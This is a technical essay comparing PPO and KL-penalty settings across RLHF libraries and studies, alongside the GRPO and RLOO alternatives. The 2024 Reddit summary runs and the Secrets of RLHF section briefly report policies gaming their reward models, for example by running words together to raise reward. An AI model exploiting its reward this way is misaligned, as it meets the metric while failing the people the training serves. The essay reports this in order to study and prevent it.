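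Several things changed between OpenAI's code and TRL, however. OpenAI's code whitened the rewards, dividing them by their standard deviation within each minibatch, and TRL left this off. OpenAI's learning rate fell to zero over the run, while TRL's stayed constant unless the user supplied a schedule. The paper's main experiments used a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, whereas TRL's "gpt2" has 124 million.

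The change in batch size may matter more. Ziegler and colleagues used a learning rate of 1.41e-5 with 1,024 answers per batch for the style tasks, and half of each for summarisation (7.07e-6 and 512). They don't state this as a rule, and the tasks differed in other ways, but extending the pattern would give a learning rate of about 3.5e-6 for a batch of 256. TRL kept 1.41e-5 but set the batch to 256, and later to 128.

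For one intermediate version of TRL, Hugging Face lists a batch size of 256, four passes over each batch and a minibatch size of 1. These settings produce 1,024 updates per batch, each based on a single answer, whereas OpenAI's produced four updates, each based on all 1,024 answers in its batch. By version 0.11.4, TRL's minibatch was the whole batch again, which brought the number of updates back to four. A paper that reports "TRL defaults, four PPO epochs" could describe either procedure, so it needs to give the version.

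Hugging Face's *Trainer* page for version 0.1.1 gives the default learning rate as 1.41e-5 in the description but 1e-05 in the function signature above it. Python uses the value in the signature, so a researcher who relied on the default and copied the description into a paper would have reported a rate 41% higher than the one in the run.

The labels in the configuration can mislead in a similar way. In version 0.11.4, `model_name` defaults to "gpt2", `query_dataset` to an IMDB dataset and `reward_model` to the film-review classifier. Hugging Face notes that the trainer uses all three only for tracking. If someone trains a large chat model without changing them, the saved configuration will still list GPT-2 and film reviews, so these fields are not reliable evidence of what researchers trained.

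### The settings side by side

The table below compares the 2019 settings for the style tasks with those in three libraries. The verl settings come from its *Config Explanation* for version 0.4.1.

CarperAI's project page lists none of trlX's default PPO values, so the trlX column shows the best settings from an automated search on the film-review task, reported in Weights & Biases' *Hyperparameter Optimization Report* (2022). Dashes mark values missing from these sources.

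| Setting | OpenAI, 2019 | TRL 0.11.4 | TRL, current | trlX, tuned run | verl 0.4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clip range | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Value clip range | – | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – |
| Value coefficient | – | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.3 | – |
| γ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| λ | – | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.948 | 1 |
| Passes per batch | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Minibatches per pass | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 4 |
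| Batch size | 1,024 | 128 | 8 per GPU | 128 | 1,024 |
| Learning rate | 1.41e-5 | 1.41e-5 | 3e-6 | 1.41e-4 | 1e-6 |
| Learning rate over time | falls to zero | constant | falls to zero | constant | constant |
| Reward whitening | on | off | off | – | – |
| Gradient clipping | – | none | 1.0 | – | 1.0 |
| Answer length in tokens | 24 | user's choice | 53 | 48 with prompt | up to 512 |

The clip range is the same in every column, and verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* page still gives 0.2 as the default. Because these libraries descend from one another, their agreement is only weak evidence that 0.2 is a good value. The trlX search probably wasn't an independent check. It produced a λ of 0.9479036…, so λ must have been varied, but the round 0.2 suggests that the clip range was held fixed. The trlX learning rate is almost exactly ten times TRL's, so it may also derive from OpenAI's.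 The value coefficient did change, to 2.3, which is 23 times TRL's 0.1. One search on a small task doesn't show that 2.3 is better in general, but it does show that 0.1 wasn't the only workable value.

verl departs furthest from the 2019 settings. Like OpenAI, it makes four updates per batch, but it does so by splitting the batch into four minibatches and using each answer once, where OpenAI used every answer four times. A λ of 1 also suits its longer answers, since the final reward then reaches every token at full weight.

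Users can change all the library values in the table. In TRL and verl, each is a named field, and OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options* lists γ and λ among the options for its training command. OpenAI's code whitens the advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, so about half the tokens in a batch count as better than expected even if all the answers were poor. TRL's configuration has a switch for whitening rewards but none for whitening advantages, while OpenRLHF lists a switch, `no_std_norm`, among its advantage options.

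### The 2023 reproduction

By 2023, few people could have run the original code to check any of this. It depended on TensorFlow 1, which newer GPUs no longer supported, and it ran out of memory on GPUs with less of it. When Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra, TRL's creator, tried to reproduce the code's results for the study published by Hugging Face, they found only one cloud provider that rented a suitable machine, which had eight 32-gigabyte V100 GPUs. Part of OpenAI's dataset was corrupted or lost, so they substituted similar data.

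The repository *lm human preference details* contains a new version of OpenAI's 2019 code in PyTorch, the framework that TRL uses. It uses OpenAI's hyperparameters and the same 124-million-parameter GPT-2. With ten random seeds per task, its learning curves on the sentiment and description tasks were nearly identical to those of the original.

The researchers had to match about two dozen details of OpenAI's code, many of them absent from the 2019 paper. For example, the code divides the model's raw outputs by the sampling temperature of 0.7 before computing probabilities. In an informal test without this step, the policy drifted from the reference model faster than expected and performance got worse. The code also gives a fixed score of −1 to any continuation without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24.

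Matching curves show that the listed details are enough to reproduce OpenAI's results, but not that each is necessary, let alone the best choice, because the study tested the effect of changing only a few. It also left out OpenAI's summarisation tasks. A single summarisation run took almost four days at $31 an hour, or about $3,000, and the researchers found the training brittle. In the run they completed, the reward rose, but the summaries showed signs of overfitting.

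### The same learning rate under a different Adam

The most surprising difference turned out to lie outside RLHF code altogether. Both frameworks offer Adam, an optimiser that keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient (m) and one of its squared gradient (v). The size of each step is roughly

learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

Adam's ε, which is unrelated to PPO's clip range, is a small constant that prevents division by zero and shrinks the steps of parameters with very small gradients. Adam's running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient (v) start at zero, so they are too close to zero at first and need a correction. PyTorch corrects v before adding ε, and TensorFlow makes the correction afterwards. PyTorch's version therefore behaves like TensorFlow's with ε multiplied by √(1 − β₂ᵗ), where t counts the updates and β₂ is normally 0.999. That factor is 0.03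 at the first update, 0.31 at the hundredth and 0.80 at the thousandth.

Early in training, then, PyTorch shrinks updates to parameters with small gradients much less than TensorFlow does. With an ε of 1e-5, the first update moves a parameter whose gradient is one millionth by 9% of the learning rate in PyTorch and 0.3% in TensorFlow. For a gradient of one thousandth, the figures are 99% and 76%.

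To measure the effect, the researchers recorded the prompts, answers and rewards from OpenAI's code and compared the first two epochs of training under each optimiser. They also wrote a PyTorch optimiser that follows TensorFlow's formula.

| After two epochs | OpenAI's TensorFlow Adam | PyTorch Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approximate KL | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
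| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

With PyTorch's Adam, the approximate KL was about six times as large, and clipping was 4.4 times as frequent. The KL here measures how far the policy had moved from the version that generated the answers, not from the reference model. The last column is the strongest evidence, because changing only the optimiser's formula brought the numbers almost back to OpenAI's.

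The effect on the finished models was less clear. Both optimisers performed about equally well with the small GPT-2. With GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, PyTorch's Adam caused spikes in the divergence from the reference model, which reached 17.5 in one run against a target of 6. The researchers suspected that Adam's aggressive early updates might also explain why the estimated divergence sometimes turns negative, a known problem, but they didn't test this.

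TRL's early trainer used PyTorch's Adam optimiser by default. It kept OpenAI's learning rate, but PyTorch's Adam takes larger steps at the start of training than OpenAI's optimiser did. A user comparing the two configurations would have seen the same value, 1.41e-5, in both.

### The 2024 sequel and the 53-token answer

In 2024, Shengyi Huang again led a team, largely different from the first, that worked on the Reddit summarization task. The team trained models from the openly released Pythia family with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size. They followed all three stages of Stiennon and colleagues' recipe and documented 25 implementation details.

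Larger models did better, as OpenAI had reported. The reward models, from smallest to largest, agreed with human choices on 63%, 67% and 69% of held-out comparisons. GPT-3.5, the judge, preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Both larger sizes beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. The PPO models wrote longer summaries than the supervised ones, which could have swayed the judge, but they still won when the researchers compared summaries of similar length.

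Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs failed. Their KL divergence from the supervised model reached about 50 and 85. They still earned a higher total reward than the healthy runs, even after the KL penalty, so someone watching only the reward curve would have picked them as the best. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. The policies had learned to run words together, in strings such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

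The study also tested reward whitening, which OpenAI's 2019 code used and TRL leaves off. With whitening on, the models wrote shorter summaries and won less often. Win rates differed little between summaries of equal length, so leaving whitening off did no harm on this task.

Hugging Face later rebuilt TRL's PPO trainer based on this study, and the current version is in the library's experimental section. Its default learning rate of 3e-6, temperature of 0.7 and linear decay all appear in the study's list of PPO settings. These settings come from summarising Reddit posts and replaced defaults that came from continuing passages of books.

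This is almost certainly where the 53 tokens come from. Stiennon and colleagues had filtered their data so that no reference summary exceeded 48 tokens, as counted by GPT-2's tokenizer. Pythia's tokenizer splits the same text a little differently, and the longest summary comes to 53 tokens, so Huang and colleagues generated exactly 53 tokens per answer. In TRL's documentation, Hugging Face describes the setting only as "Length of the response". Fifty-three tokens is about 40 English words, enough for a summary of a Reddit post. If a newcomer trains a general chatbot without changing the setting, the reward model will score answers that break off after two or three sentences.

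OpenAI searched for a good learning rate separately at each of the three stages. Huang and colleagues instead used 3e-6 for all three, without a search, to make their pipeline simpler and easier to reproduce. This rate worked well for the two larger models, but the study doesn't show that it is a good rate for PPO in particular.

TRL did not keep all of the study's settings. The study used an Adam ε of 1e-5, while TRL's current default is 1e-8, a thousand times smaller, which limits updates to parameters with small gradients even less. TRL also handles unfinished answers differently. Huang and colleagues gave −1 to any summary without an end-of-text token, because the reward model had only learned to score complete ones, whereas TRL subtracts a penalty that the user chooses. With a penalty of 1, an unfinished summary with a score of 4.5 would get 3.5 in TRL, compared with −1 in the study,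 so the policy would have much less incentive to finish its summaries in TRL.

By default, TRL applies no such penalty and doesn't cut answers at the end-of-text token. Hugging Face recommends the penalty and turned on both options for its own benchmark. There, a 1-billion-parameter PPO model beat the reference summaries 64.7% of the time, against 33.0% for the supervised model, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. These results support the benchmark's settings, which differ from the trainer's defaults.

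## Whether PPO's value model and clipping were needed

When ChatGPT appeared, people in the field largely knew that OpenAI had used a variant of PPO, and Lambert recalls that many early projects built on it. PPO came from research on simulated robots and video games. Its value model and clip range solve problems from that research that may not arise with a pretrained language model.

### What the two parts are for

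A simulated robot learning to walk starts with random movements and collects a reward at every moment. The total over hundreds of moments depends on many accidents, and a good early step may come before an unrelated fall. If the trainer credited every movement with the total, the credit would be right on average but very noisy, and learning would take a huge number of attempts. The value model reduces this noise by predicting the reward still to come. If the prediction drops after a movement, that movement was probably a mistake. This method introduces bias, because errors in the predictions become errors in the credit.

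Clipping addresses a different problem, overly large policy updates. If one such update ruins a robot's gait, all the new data will show the robot falling over, and the policy may never recover.

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that fine-tuning a language model is a much easier problem. The policy already writes well and has only a few likely tokens to choose from at each step. In a fine-tuned Llama model with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the most likely token had about 60% of the probability after the first step, and the top 16 together had over 90%. The environment adds no randomness, since each token is simply appended to the existing text. The reward model scores only the finished answer. They conclude that a trainer can treat the whole answer as one action and skip predicting the reward from partial answers.

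The last of these points is also an argument for using a value model. A single score for a long answer doesn't show which part earned it, and a good value model could help identify that part. Much of the later disagreement is about whether anyone can train one that is good enough.

The value model also takes a lot of GPU memory, because it is usually about as large as the policy and the trainer has to update it too. In a common setup, each trained parameter takes 16 bytes for its weight, its gradient and Adam's running averages, while a frozen parameter takes 2. With 7-billion-parameter models, the policy and the value model then need 112 gigabytes each, and the reference and reward models need 14 each. Dropping the value model cuts the total from 252 to 140 gigabytes, not counting the memory for the text being processed.

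### REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO

The simplest alternative is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The policy writes an answer y to a prompt x and gets a reward R. The trainer then changes the policy's parameters in the direction

(R − b) × ∇ log π(y|x)

where ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction that makes the answer more probable, and b is a baseline. If the reward is above the baseline, the answer becomes more likely, and otherwise less likely. Every token in the answer gets the same credit.

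The baseline doesn't change the average direction of training as long as it doesn't depend on the answer. Giving every possible answer the same extra credit has no effect on average, because their probabilities must still add up to 1. But a good baseline reduces noise. Suppose all answers score between 4 and 6. Without a baseline, the trainer makes every answer it samples more likely, including the bad ones, and the better ones pull ahead only after many samples. With a baseline of 5, it immediately makes answers that score below 5 less likely. Ahmadian and colleagues used the average of all rewards so far in training as the baseline.

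That average ignores how hard the prompt is. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) has the policy write several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's baseline is the average reward of the others. GRPO uses the average of the whole group, including the answer itself, and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

A(i) = (r(i) − mean) / (standard deviation + δ)

where δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on mobile networks, gives this formula and calls GRPO the "de facto" choice for training models to reason, which shows how far the method has spread.

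Take one prompt with four answers that score 1, 0, 0 and 1, and ignore the KL penalty.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| RLOO baseline | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| RLOO advantage | 0.67 | −0.67 | −0.67 | 0.67 |
| GRPO baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GRPO advantage | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The two baselines look different but hardly matter. RLOO's advantage is always the distance from the group average multiplied by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of answers. Here that is 0.5 × 4/3 = 0.67. The real difference is GRPO's division. The standard deviation in the example is 0.5, which doubles the distance of 0.5 to 1. (PyTorch's standard function divides by K − 1 instead of K unless told otherwise, which gives 0.58 and advantages of ±0.87, so even this small example depends on a default.)

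If all four answers score the same, both methods give them advantages of zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. The methods differ most when the scores are almost the same. With rewards of 2.01, 1.99, 1.99 and 2.01, RLOO's advantages shrink to ±0.013, but GRPO's are still about ±1. Learned reward models produce such scores, unlike programs that mark answers right or wrong, and GRPO may then train on differences that are mostly noise. Hugging Face plans to have TRL warn users when a group's standard deviation falls to around 0.01. However, dividing by the standard deviation also makes GRPO's advantages independent of how widely a reward model's scores are spread, which can differ between reward models.

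GRPO drops PPO's value model. As *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, it changes only how it computes advantages and keeps PPO's probability ratio and clipping rule. The 2024 form of RLOO has neither a value model nor clipping.

### The 2024 experiments

Ahmadian and colleagues, most of them at Cohere, tested the components of PPO on two tasks that many newcomers have used: the Reddit summaries from OpenAI's 2020 project and Anthropic's HH dialogues. They trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on both tasks and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the dialogues.

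*Back to Basics* first varied λ, which determines how much PPO relies on the value model. With Llama, it tested values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward rose with each increase and was highest at λ = 1, where PPO relies on the value model least. Turning off clipping for both the policy and the value model then made no meaningful difference. When it was on, clipping had affected less than 5% of the loss on average, for every model and dataset. Also removing the probability ratio raised the reward slightly.

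The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each method's answers to reference answers from the datasets. "Stripped PPO", which the paper calls vanilla policy gradient, keeps PPO's value model but sets λ = 1 and removes clipping and the ratio.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLOO, 4 answers | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, 2 answers | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
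| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Stripped PPO | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

The paper concludes that PPO "is not the right tool for doing RL in RLHF". The middle rows allow a more precise reading. Switching from PPO to stripped PPO, which keeps the value model, gained 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points. Switching from stripped PPO to REINFORCE, which has no value model, gained only another 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0. The value model was therefore mostly a waste of memory in these experiments, but it wasn't the source of PPO's large deficit. The more likely cause is λ, since clipping had little effect by itself. RLOO's further gains come from generating several answers per prompt, which takes extra time.

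The 32.0% result for PPO with Llama is suspiciously low. That model's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39 for stripped PPO, 47 for REINFORCE and about 60 for RLOO. GPT-4 judged which answer was more helpful, and a 16-token reply rarely wins that comparison. Something had gone wrong in this run, and a different PPO setup might have avoided it. The researchers tried only two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO, so neither method was tuned much.

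The clipping result also depends on the setup. Each batch of answers produced only two updates, and clipping never acts on the first, so it could affect at most half of the updates. TRL's defaults make four updates per batch, which gives the policy more time to drift. The experiments show that clipping is unnecessary when the trainer reuses its data very little.

Ahmadian and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't check GPT-4's evaluations against human judgments or study what happens when a policy learns to exploit its reward model.

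### What "Secrets of RLHF" had found a year earlier

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), from Fudan University and ByteDance, had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. They found that PPO fails easily and that implementation details decide whether training stays stable. In their runs with standard PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward kept rising and the loss settled, but human and GPT-4 judges saw no matching improvement because the policy had found patterns that the reward model scored too highly.

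They then tested the known tricks for PPO, mostly one at a time. Dividing the rewards by their running spread didn't help. Normalising and capping them helped for a while. Only a KL penalty and a bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied gave lasting stability, and the bonus failed if its threshold was off by 10%. The team recommended the KL penalty.

Neither measure is the value model or the clip range. The two papers agree on clipping. Zheng and colleagues found that different clip values had little effect and didn't stabilise training the way a KL penalty did. Their setup split each batch into four minibatches, which gave clipping more opportunity to affect the updates, so the agreement is more convincing. The papers don't directly conflict on the value model, because Zheng and colleagues never trained without one. They found that initialising it from the reward model or from the supervised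 model led to similar results, and that training it for a while before updating the policy made the early phase steadier.

They also varied λ. Training was numerically unstable at 0, and the estimates were noisier at 1. They used 0.9 for all their other experiments because most earlier implementations had.

### Long answers and the return of the value model

The case for simpler methods grew stronger after January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model it had trained with GRPO to reason at length before answering. PPO with its usual settings did very badly on tasks that required such long reasoning. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, with a program checking the final answers. The model scored 35.8% on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, when trained with GRPO, but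 only 5.6% when trained with PPO, which also made its answers steadily shorter.

One of the two causes the ByteDance researchers found was starting the value model from the reward model, which the OpenRLHF paper recommends. A reward model learns to score complete answers, so it tends to give low scores to unfinished ones. Suppose it gives 0.2 after the first paragraph, 0.5 halfway through and 0.9 near the end, just because the answer looks more complete. PPO counts each rise as better-than-expected progress. Early tokens have more of these rises ahead of them than late ones, so they get more credit whatever their quality. According to the researchers, this makes the policy write shorter answers. The 16-token answers in *Back to Basics* may have had the same cause, although nobody has tested this.

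The other cause was the value of λ. Yuan and colleagues trace the usual setting of 0.95 to robot simulations and Atari games, where rewards accumulate throughout an episode and their totals are noisy. When a long answer receives a single reward at the end, a λ of 0.95 mainly stops that reward from reaching the earlier tokens.

The researchers kept PPO's value model and repaired it. They trained it for 100 steps before changing the policy. They used a λ of 1 to train the value model, so that it learned directly from the final rewards, and a λ slightly below 1 to compute the policy's advantages. The score rose to 41.9%, ahead of GRPO. With longer answers allowed, it was 48.8%, compared with 38.9% for GRPO. The two methods scored about the same on science questions and programming problems, which were not the focus of the training.

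A month later, *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same team, added five more changes. Two of them concern the settings in this section. One makes λ grow with the answer length l, as 1 − 1/(0.05 l), and the other makes the clip range asymmetric, with 0.2 below and 0.28 above. The table shows AIME 2024 scores, including those with one change removed at a time.

| Version | Score |
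| --- | --- |
| Standard PPO (λ 0.95, clip range 0.2) | 5 |
| GRPO, DeepSeek's result | 47 |
| DAPO, an improved GRPO | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without pretraining the value model | 11 |
| VAPO without a separate λ for the value model | 33 |
| VAPO without adapting λ to length | 45 |
| VAPO without the wider upper clip limit | 46 |

Removing any of the other three changes lowered the score by 5 to 7 points. The formula for λ gives 0.95 for a 400-token answer and 0.998 for a 10,000-token answer, but at any length the final reward's direct weight on the first token is practically zero. The training signal for early tokens therefore comes almost entirely from the value model, which explains why a badly initialised one ruins training. *VAPO* tries to make the value model accurate enough to rely on heavily, whereas *Back to Basics* avoided its errors by relying on it less.

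Clipping mattered here too, but the 14-point improvement came from loosening the upper limit, so it doesn't show that PPO needed its clip range of 0.2. At 0.2, the training objective gives no incentive to raise a token's probability from 1% to more than 1.2% in one batch, so rare but useful choices become more common only slowly. The researchers kept the lower limit tight so that training wouldn't push the probabilities of such tokens to zero. Their standard PPO run made 16 updates per batch, eight times as many as in *Back to Basics*, so the limits had far more chances to take effect.

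VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO on AIME 2024 is weaker evidence for value models than it looks, because some of VAPO's seven changes, such as extra training on correct answers, don't involve the value model. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so ten points are three problems, although the researchers averaged over 32 attempts and got 60 to 61 in three separate runs.

### Task, tuning or scale

Tuning explains a good part of the conflict. The *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) paper compares PPO and GRPO on a set of mathematics problems. PPO did much worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95, which the paper calls "the default value in most open-source PPO implementations", but almost as well with λ at 1. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate R1, describes two more projects that used a λ of 1. Open-Reasoner-Zero found plain PPO stable, and in Logic-RL PPO clearly beat GRPO. Anyone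 who compared the two methods with a library's default λ could have concluded that value models don't work for reasoning, when the problem was the λ setting.

But a λ of 1 is not always best. Yuan and colleagues got 41.9% with a λ of 0.99 for the policy and 29.4% with 1. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), PPO became unstable at 1 but not at lower values, though these runs used only four to eight problems.

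The usefulness of a value model also depends on the task. Short summaries and chat replies have few steps for it to tell apart, while in a long calculation one wrong step can spoil everything after it. This fits the results from Cohere and ByteDance, but the results for search agents are more mixed. *Search-R1* (2025) trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to use a search engine. GRPO learned faster but then collapsed, PPO was slower but stable, and both ended up with similar results. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) also reports that GRPO often collapsed. PPO did better on questions that need one search and GRPO on questions that need several, the reverse of what we would expect if value models helped more with longer tasks. REINFORCE was as stable as PPO in that study, so the missing value model alone can't explain GRPO's collapses. GRPO's division by the standard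 deviation may be one cause.

The effect of model size is hard to separate from that of the task, since the 7-billion-parameter models mostly wrote short answers and the 32-billion-parameter ones long ones. Batch size is easier to study. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models and the rest on control tasks. PPO generally did better with small batches. With larger batches, GRPO often beat versions of PPO that relied heavily on the value model and matched those that relied on it lightly. GRPO needed larger batches to catch up on longer and more complex tasks. Batch size is the best explanation so far, because averaging over many answers removes the same noise that a value model removes. Newcomers with a single GPU train with small batches, which favour a value model, but they don't have enough memory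 for one.

*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) notes that group averages generally can't replace a value model in ordinary reinforcement learning, yet PPO, GRPO and even REINFORCE work well on language models. This supports Ahmadian and colleagues' premise that language models are an unusually easy case. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), by contrast, adopts Yuan and colleagues' two repairs, finds them insufficient, and has the value model write out its reasoning before making a prediction.

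### PPO's move to TRL's experimental part

TRL 1.0, released on 31 March 2026, includes RLOO and GRPO among its stable trainers, but users import PPO from `trl.experimental.ppo`. Stable trainers keep their interface within a major version, while experimental ones can change at any time.

Hugging Face doesn't give a specific reason for PPO's place, but its general criterion for promoting a method is "the ratio between maintenance cost and actual usage", which doesn't include test results. PPO is relatively hard to maintain because it needs a second network in training and a way of computing advantages that none of the other main trainers use. RLOO and GRPO share large parts of their code almost line for line, so maintaining both takes little more work than maintaining one.

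Demand is harder to judge because Hugging Face reports 3 million downloads a month for TRL as a whole but gives no figures for single trainers. It names KTO and several newer methods as the next candidates for promotion, and PPO isn't among them. Research may have influenced the move indirectly, since people who read that GRPO works better, or who want to copy DeepSeek, will use PPO less. But the move doesn't show that PPO is worse, and Hugging Face's own comparison lists OpenRLHF and verl as still offering it.

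Hugging Face kept PPO's default λ of 0.95 and its default clip range. That λ is defensible for the default 53-token answers, but it failed for long reasoning in experiments at DeepSeek and ByteDance. The configuration also has only one λ for both the policy and the value model, and one clip range for both the upper and lower limits. A user who wants to try ByteDance's separate λs or its wider upper limit has to edit the trainer's code.

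## The KL penalty and its removal as a default

Most of PPO's settings passed from one library to the next with little discussion, but the KL penalty is an exception. In 2025 Hugging Face turned it off by default in TRL's GRPO trainer and explained why in the documentation. Its reasons were based on models trained on mathematics with checkable answers, whereas RLHF had used the penalty mainly to protect against errors in a learned reward model.

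### From log-probabilities to a penalised reward

For every token in an answer, the trainer takes the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave it and subtracts the logarithm of the probability that the reference model gives it. Call the difference the token's log ratio, Δ. The penalised reward for the whole answer is

reward = score − β × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … )

Huang and colleagues give a small example in their 2023 reproduction of OpenAI's code. The prompt is "usually" and GPT-2 answers ", he would". After one update, the log-probabilities could look like this:

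| Token | Reference model | Policy | Log ratio Δ | k3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| , | −3.3213 | −3.6528 | −0.3315 | 0.0616 |
| he | −4.9980 | −5.0406 | −0.0426 | 0.0009 |
| would | −3.8690 | −3.2339 | 0.6351 | 0.1650 |
| Sum | | | 0.2610 | 0.2275 |

The policy raised the probability of "would" from 2.1% to 3.9% and made the other two tokens slightly less likely. With a score of 0.4 and a β of 0.2, the answer's reward after the KL penalty is 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.261 = 0.348.

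The worked line in the 2023 text omits the minus sign. It multiplies the log ratios by β and adds them to the score, which would give 0.452. OpenAI's code subtracts them, as does the formula Lambert gives for the same reward in *Lecture 10*. A trainer written from the text alone would reward the policy for moving away from the reference model.

Two of the three log ratios are negative, although a KL divergence can't be. The sum is an estimate from one answer, and these estimates average out to the true divergence over many answers. If the average stays negative, the trainer is probably computing probabilities under different conditions from those used for sampling.

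The last column of the table holds another estimate of the same quantity. John Schulman, then at OpenAI, described it in a 2020 note as k3, and the plain log ratio as k1:

k3 = exp(−Δ) − 1 + Δ

The term exp(−Δ) averages 1 over the policy's own samples, so k3 has the same average as the log ratio. But k3 is never negative and usually varies less from one answer to the next. On these three tokens it gives 0.227 instead of 0.261.

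β has an exact meaning if training runs until nothing more can improve. The best policy then multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(score/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With β at 0.2, a one-point lead in score makes an answer 148 times as likely relative to its rival as it was before. With β at 0.05, the factor is about 485 million. A small β therefore restrains a policy mainly by slowing it down, and how far the policy gets also depends on when the user stops.

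### A controller that looked for β

OpenAI's 2019 team didn't try to guess β in advance. They chose a target for the divergence, and a controller adjusted β after every batch:

error = KL / target − 1, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + error × n / horizon)

Here n is the number of answers in the batch. For the style tasks, β started at 0.15, the target was 6 and the horizon was 10,000. If the divergence stays at 12, twice the target, the error is 1, which the code cuts to 0.2. With TRL's early batch of 256 answers, β then grows by 0.5% per update and takes about 136 updates to double. With OpenAI's batch of 1,024, it grows by 2% and takes about 34. Doubling takes roughly 35,000 answers in both cases, because the horizon is measured in answers, not updates. One pass through the 25,000 training reviews in IMDB would therefore end before β had doubled.

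This also explains a hard-coded number in RL4LMs. The 2019 paper gives the controller's speed as 0.1, which is about the batch size of 1,024 divided by 10,000. RL4LMs copied the 0.1 without adjusting it for batch size, so a user who trains on 64 answers at a time gets a controller that reacts 16 times as fast per answer as OpenAI's did.

The KL target applies to the sum over the whole answer, so it is stricter per token for longer answers. OpenAI's answers had 24 tokens, so a target of 6 allowed an average log ratio of 0.25 per token. In an answer of 500 tokens, the same target allows 0.012. TRL's default target was 6 regardless of length, so users who trained on longer answers set a much tighter limit per token, probably without knowing it.

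Lambert points out that with a KL target, runs with different random seeds end up at the same divergence, which makes them easier to compare than runs with a fixed β. He also describes how practitioners went back to a small constant β, or to none. Hugging Face deleted TRL's controller when it rewrote the PPO trainer after version 0.11.4. PyTorch's reinforcement learning library still includes the controller and links to OpenAI's 2019 code as the source, and OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.kl_controller* cites the 2019 paper for the same class.

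### The settings by library and version

| Library and trainer | β | Fixed or adaptive | Estimator | Where it applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2019 | 0.15 at the start | adaptive, target 6 | log ratio | reward |
| TRL PPO, 0.11.4 | 0.2 at the start | adaptive, target 6 | log ratio | reward |
| TRL PPO, current | 0.05 | fixed | log ratio | reward |
| OpenRLHF, 70B launch command | 0.01 | fixed | log ratio | reward |
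| TRL RLOO, current | 0.05 | fixed | log ratio | reward |
| TRL GRPO, 0.14.0 | 0.04 | fixed | k3 | loss |
| TRL GRPO, current | 0 | fixed | k3, if turned on | loss |
| open-instruct, current | 0.05 | fixed | – | loss |
| Unsloth GRPO | 0 | fixed | – | – |

Some of these values can be traced to published papers. TRL's current PPO value of 0.05 matches the one in the 2024 study of Reddit summaries that the trainer is based on. The 0.04 in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* for version 0.14.0 is the value used in DeepSeekMath, the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO. The training in that paper was on mathematics, but it used a learned reward model.

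The entries in the last column depend on the method. The PPO and RLOO trainers subtract the penalty from the reward, as OpenAI did in 2019. The GRPO trainers follow DeepSeekMath and add the penalty to the loss as a separate term. SWIFT, a training toolkit from Alibaba's ModelScope, does the same with the k3 estimator. The two placements look interchangeable, and the coefficient is called β in both.

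### Why the place and the estimator matter

The KL penalty affects the policy only through its gradient, which depends on whether the penalty is in the reward or the loss. In the reward, the penalty becomes part of each token's credit, which determines how strongly training pushes that token's probability up or down. Because each token affects the ones that follow, its share of the penalty is −β times the sum of its own log ratio and all later ones. When the penalty is in the loss, the usual code differentiates each token's term separately, so the gradient leaves out the token's effect on later terms.

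The next table shows the difference for the three tokens from the example. It gives the penalty's push on each token for a β of 0.2, before any baseline or value model. A positive number makes the token more likely. The middle column uses Schulman's k2, which is half the squared log ratio.

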